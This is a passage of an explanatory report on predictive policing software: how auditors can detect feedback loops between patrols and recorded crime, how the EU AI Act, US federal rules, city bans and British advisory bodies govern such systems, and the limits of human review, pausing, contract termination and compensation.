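Vendors often protect their code and training data as trade secrets, which Butt lists among the obstacles to challenging a forecast in court. But auditors can do most of the audit above without the code, using forecasts, patrol logs and crime records, which the police should own. Only the second model and the reruns of old versions require working copies of the software, and a contract can give auditors access to those copies under a duty of confidentiality.

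The Dutch experience suggests that auditors' access to a model depends more on the contract with its supplier than on its mathematics. The Algemene Rekenkamer's auditors could inspect most of the nine models and found them explainable in outline. The exception was an algorithm for checking passport photographs. The responsible agency had outsourced it and did not know what the algorithm took into account. In Chicago, the obstacle was the police department itself. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the heat list only after a long legal battle, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

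The police's argument that publication could help offenders is stronger. A burglar could use the list of tonight's boxes to avoid patrols, and the list of held-back boxes to find places where a patrol is unlikely. Auditors need both lists, but the public does not need them while they are in use.

Delaying the release of maps protects less than it seems to. PredPol's boxes in Southwest Los Angeles moved so little that a month-old map would still have revealed much of the current one. Each city should measure how long its boxes last before deciding how long to wait, though it can publish district totals sooner. Randomly choosing which half of the boxes to patrol also helps, because even someone with the current map would not know which ones had patrols.

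Other information would help offenders very little, such as the share of records that came from officers' own discoveries, the error rate in each district or the number of searches that found nothing. The Dutch police published CAS's variables on their website while the system was still in use. Publishing the overall level of enforcement might even reduce crime, as it did in the Rajasthan checkpoint simulations.

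## Who can restrict, correct or stop a system

An audit may show that a forecast keeps rising because of what officers themselves find, but whether anyone treats that as a fault depends on what the system is for. A police chief who wants drug arrests may be content with software that sends officers to the same corner every night, but a council that wants fewer overdoses or equal treatment of neighbourhoods should not be.

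Elected officials usually set the broad aims of policing, but an analyst or a vendor often picks the column of data the model predicts. In practice, whoever picks it decides much of what the system is used to achieve. The column is only a proxy for an aim and may not match it.

| Aim | Common stand-in | How the stand-in can improve while the aim suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Catching offenders | Arrests | Officers make easy arrests for minor offences and solve fewer burglaries |
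| Less crime | Recorded crime | Victims stop calling, or police stop writing their reports down |
| Less harm to victims | Recorded crime weighted by seriousness | Police log a wounding as a minor assault |
| Public trust | Few complaints | People no longer expect a complaint to achieve anything |
| Equal treatment | Equal patrols per resident | Officers on those patrols search one group far more often |

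In 2013 a London constable, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that police were downgrading offences or leaving them out of the figures. The UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police crime statistics for England and Wales in January 2014. Later that year, inspectors estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them, including 26% of sexual offences and 33% of violent ones. The committee blamed numerical targets, while the inspectors also found poor supervision and heavy workloads.

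Forces then began to record more honestly. Police-recorded violence rose by more than a fifth over the following year, while the national victimisation survey showed no such increase. A forecasting model trained on data from before and after the change would have registered the change in recording as a surge in violence, largest where police had previously hidden the most.

Some stand-ins for crime are harder to distort than others. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, proposed by Lawrence Sherman and colleagues in 2016, weights each offence by the starting-point sentence in sentencing guidelines. It leaves out offences that police discover themselves, because those measure police activity. A system that forecast this index would therefore avoid most of the detection loop. It would also ignore drug dealing, which some residents badly want police to deal with, so choosing the index is a political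 decision as well as a technical one.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places heavier duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit an offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their movements. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

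The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, other information can take a system outside the ban only if it is real and substantial. The guidelines give the example of a banned system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission also considers the ban likely to cover a system that scores children partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends.

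Chicago's heat list would have been a harder case. It scored people partly on arrests, which a police force could call verifiable facts. But an arrest from three years ago is weak evidence that someone is involved in a crime now, and the guidelines do not settle the point. They are also non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. By early 2026 none had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

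Place-based prediction falls outside the ban because it does not assess individuals. The Commission gives the example of a system that scores areas for burglary or knife crime so police can decide where to patrol. If software then uses an area's score to rate a person who lives there, the Commission treats that as person-based prediction.

### The duty to limit feedback loops

Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must prevent feedback loops where they can and otherwise minimise the risk, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This duty bears directly on the detection loop, since the article describes feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers must also address any loops that remain with "appropriate mitigation measures".

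The condition that a system must "continue to learn" leaves a gap, because a vendor could argue that a model with fixed parameters has stopped learning. Yet PredPol's forecast rises after a new incident even if nobody re-estimates its parameters. Article 10 partly fills this gap. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires developers to examine their data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", whether or not the system continues to learn. But it concerns the data used to train and test a model, which may not include the records that patrols add later. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in Article 15.

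The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of police forces that use a high-risk system. They must assign trained people to oversee the system, and they must monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the regulator, though they need not hand over sensitive operational data. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is "sufficiently representative". A force whose drug records come almost entirely from two neighbourhoods would struggle to show that its data meets this requirement.

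The same article requires forces to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A detection loop can take years to develop, so a force could obey this rule and still delete the evidence an auditor would need.

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most place-based forecasts probably do not qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to clarify which systems do. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*. In its law enforcement examples, the Commission does not count forecasts of where and when crime is likely as high-risk, provided they do not point to identifiable people. It also excludes crime scores for neighbourhoods, software that schedules patrol shifts and customs systems that assess cargo.

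Under the Commission's reading, PredPol and Precobs would fall outside the duty to limit feedback loops, although most research on such loops concerns systems like them. CAS probably would too, though this is less certain because it counted known suspects living near each square. The reading fits the text, which refers to the risk of "a natural person" offending, but it fits the systems' effects less well because officers sent to a square stop the people they meet there. The Commission could add place-based forecasts to the high-risk list by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months.

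In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the dates, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) enacted the delay. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from | Person-based systems | Place-based systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in Article 5(1)(d) | 2 February 2025 | Only if they rely solely on profiling or personality traits | Not covered |
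| High-risk duties for new systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Covered | Not covered, under the draft guidelines |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly | Covered | Not covered, under the draft guidelines |

A police force that starts using a person-based system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Monthly retraining might not count as a significant change in design, even though retraining is how a feedback loop grows.

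### American federal rules and city bans

The United States has no equivalent law. Federal agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which does not bind city or state police. Its main safeguards cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil liberties or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to document that they do this, and must stop using any system that does not comply.

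Law enforcement has no general exemption from the OMB memorandum's safeguards for high-impact AI. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* lists certain law enforcement activities among the memorandum's examples of high-impact uses. But the safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) criticised the previous version's broad exemptions and waivers. FedScoop found that few agencies have reported using waivers so far. One example is a document search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory.

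An agency may find it easier to argue that its system falls outside the definition of high-impact AI. When the Border Patrol tips off local police about a driver, the officer finds a traffic offence to justify the stop. The agency could argue that the offence, not the algorithm, was the principal basis for the stop. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, warns that AI could replace evidence as the justification for police action. A rule based only on the officer's stated reason would miss this.

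The memorandum also requires monitoring that can detect changes in the data or in how an agency uses a system. An agency could use this monitoring to look for a feedback loop, but nothing requires it to separate crimes that police discover from crimes reported to them. The independent reviewer of each impact assessment works for the agency.

States are only beginning to act on police AI. In late November 2026, New York lawmakers were still weighing how much oversight it needs (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*). Sponsors of a New Jersey bill want to learn how police use the technology before deciding on limits (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

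In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. It had been one of the first places to try PredPol's forecasting software. The city council can make an exception if peer-reviewed research supports the technology and it will not perpetuate bias, and the company welcomed that wording. The police chief had already suspended the software in 2017, so the ban did not change patrols. Comparing crime or arrests before and after June 2020 therefore cannot measure the effect of removing the forecasts.

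Oakland followed in January 2021 with a ban on forecasts of both places and people. Its ordinance exempts software that only maps past crime, so Oakland's police could obey the ban and still have a detection loop. In the Baltimore simulations, a map of the past month's crime also had such a loop, and was less fair between neighbourhoods than PredPol.

New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed facial recognition again in 2022 for investigations of violent crime. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, apparently in breach of the remaining limits. Although this case involved facial recognition, a ban on predictive policing would be just as easy to evade if nobody outside the police checked what officers receive from private companies.

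### Britain's advisory bodies

Britain has no law specifically on predictive policing, but general data protection and equality law applies. Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty covers crime forecasts about places as well as people, so it applies to systems that the EU's high-risk rules leave out, but it does not specifically require forces to check for feedback loops.

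Several forces also take advice from ethics committees. The best known advises West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner. In 2020 it considered a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had first reported an accuracy of up to 75%, then found a coding error and put the true figure below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support the proposal to continue, and the tool never went into use. The committee publishes its papers, so the public could read about the error.

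Such a committee can only advise the chief constable, who decides. It also depends on the papers the force gives it. If nobody reports back after each retraining, its members have no way to notice that patrols are gradually concentrating in particular areas.

The government's January 2026 white paper on police reform promised a national centre for AI in policing, Police.AI, and a public register of the AI tools that forces use. A register would help outsiders ask the right questions, but it would reveal the risk of a feedback loop only if its entries listed the source of each system's records. Ministers also plan to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, which would remove one of the two offices that the West Midlands committee advises.

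*Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the campaign group Liberty, calls for binding rules that require independent tests before and during use and a traceable record of every decision, with a regulator that has the power to enforce them. It describes predictive policing as discriminatory but does not list an outright ban among its demands. The demands would rule out any system that tests show to be unsafe or discriminatory, or that nobody can audit.

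### What human review can catch

All these regimes rely on a person who can overrule the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

Operators of Precobs can reject an alarm before it reaches patrols, and Dutch information desks compared CAS's maps with other intelligence, but there seem to be no published figures on how often staff overrode either system or whether they were right to. The trials in Philadelphia and the logs from Los Angeles show that officers often did not go to the forecast areas, or stayed only briefly. They may have done so out of good judgement or boredom, or because of an emergency call.

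Evidence from outside policing is mixed on whether human oversight works. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score looked odd. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect.

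A feedback loop is harder to catch than a wrong score because no single output needs to look odd. Suppose a sergeant approves 20 boxes for each of three shifts a day, or about 21,900 a year. Each box has more recorded crime than the boxes left out, so every approval is reasonable on the information available. The sergeant does not see how many visits it took to produce those records, or what officers would have found elsewhere. The system might be retrained once in that year. That retraining influences the loop more than any single approval, but the sergeant has no say in it.

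Overrides can strengthen the feedback loop. If a sergeant replaces a predicted box with a street where officers made several arrests last month, the new choice is based on the same kind of record the system learns from. Overrides weaken the loop only when they are based on something else, such as a complaint from a school or random selection. A force could learn whether its overrides strengthen or weaken the loop by requiring staff to log a reason for each one and comparing what officers find in the replacement boxes with what they find in the rest.

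Review would do more good when a system is being retrained. A reviewer with the power to reject the new model could compare its map with the last few and ask which records caused the differences.

### Prohibition, regulation and unaided judgement

The case for a ban is strongest for lists of people. In its pilot, Chicago's list did not make the people on it safer, and it seems to have led to more arrests. Even with better data, a list would still place suspicion on people for what they might do, whereas the AI Act's preamble states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

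Supporters of a ban on the maps point out that police have refused to release patrol logs, shut down systems without measuring their effects and trained some on data from periods of unlawful policing. Regulation that depends on audits will fail if nobody carries them out. A ban is also easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish that a force uses the software, not estimate what it does.

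Supporters of regulated use reply that crime is concentrated, that its victims often live in the same neighbourhoods, and that patrols at hot spots reduce it. A forecast built on victims' reports largely avoids the detection loop. These claims are well supported, but they are mostly evidence for hot spot patrols. In the Foothill division of Los Angeles, recorded crime was almost the same on days when officers were given PredPol's map as on days when they were given an analyst's. Anyone who wants to keep forecasting software should have to show what it adds to a plain map of last year's crime reports.

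A third argument against the ban is that the feedback loop may continue, with less evidence of it, if patrols return to officers' unaided judgement. Without software, officers go where they remember making arrests. As in the urn model, their memory holds finds but few of the visits that found nothing, and auditors cannot inspect it.

The comparison is not quite even, though, because people who learn separately make different mistakes. In the urn model with two equal areas and one starting record in each, a single citywide database produces a patrol split that varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If ten sergeants each directed a tenth of the patrols from their own experience, the standard deviation of the city's overall split would be only about nine points (calculated here), because their errors would partly cancel. Sergeants who had all learned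 the same prejudices would lose much of that advantage. Software's errors also look objective, which can make them harder for a resident to dispute.

The third argument is a case for keeping records, which a city can do without buying a forecast. The city could ban lists of people, log every patrol whether or not software directed it, and allow a place-based forecast only while comparisons with a plain map show a benefit. The vendor would have to prove that benefit. A city that banned forecasts altogether could still use its records to find feedback loops in its policing.

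### Powers to pause, correct, end and compensate

Whoever finds a loop needs a power that fits it. The table compares four.

| Power | Who may hold it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause retraining | Police chief; in the EU, a regulator if the system is high-risk | New incidents still change the forecast, and uneven patrols continue |
| Require exploration | Police chief; a city council through its budget or contract | Reported crime still varies with trust in the police |
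| End the contract | Police force or city council | Old records, scores and habits remain |
| Compensate people | Courts and governments | The system itself, unless the order or settlement also changes it |

Pausing retraining may achieve little. As in the earlier PredPol example, a single offence that officers log can raise an area's forecast the next day without any retraining. An order to pause would also have to keep offences that officers find themselves out of the daily inputs. Even then, the frozen model would keep whatever imbalance it had already learned, so a pause is useful mainly as a temporary measure.

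Of the four options, only required exploration produces the data needed to correct the forecast. It means sending some patrols to random places and weighting the records to account for the chance that police would visit each place. Hardly any official has explicit power to require it. A European regulator could perhaps treat random patrols as one of the "appropriate mitigation measures" in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but only for high-risk systems. An American council could make a fixed share of random patrols a condition of paying for the software. In Britain, elected politicians may not direct individual deployments, so the decision would rest with the chief constable.

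Ending a contract is the simplest step and the one authorities have used most. When the contract ends, it should require the vendor to hand over old forecasts and model versions. Otherwise authorities can lose the evidence along with the software, as many of PredPol's former customers did.

Regulators and equality bodies can use their powers only if they know what a system does. The amended AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents about AI systems, but they must now send the request to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. That authority can obtain the documents from the developer or the police, but it may have few to pass on for a place-based system outside the high-risk rules.

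Some people flagged by risk-scoring systems have received compensation. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents on their likelihood of offending and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. The deputies cited some families for offences such as tall grass. Four residents sued, and in a December 2024 settlement the office admitted violating their constitutional rights and paid $105,000. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk model that included nationality. The government has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim.

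In both cases, officials could identify the people they had wronged. It is harder to identify the people harmed by a feedback loop in a map. Suppose the loop raises the number of stops in a neighbourhood from 500 to 1,000 a year. Half of those 1,000 stops would not have happened without it, but nobody can say which half, and the officer may have had a lawful reason for each one. A court that looks at one stop at a time will probably find nothing to compensate. A city could instead pay for something that benefits the whole neighbourhood, or clear the records of minor offences that police discovered there while the loop was running.
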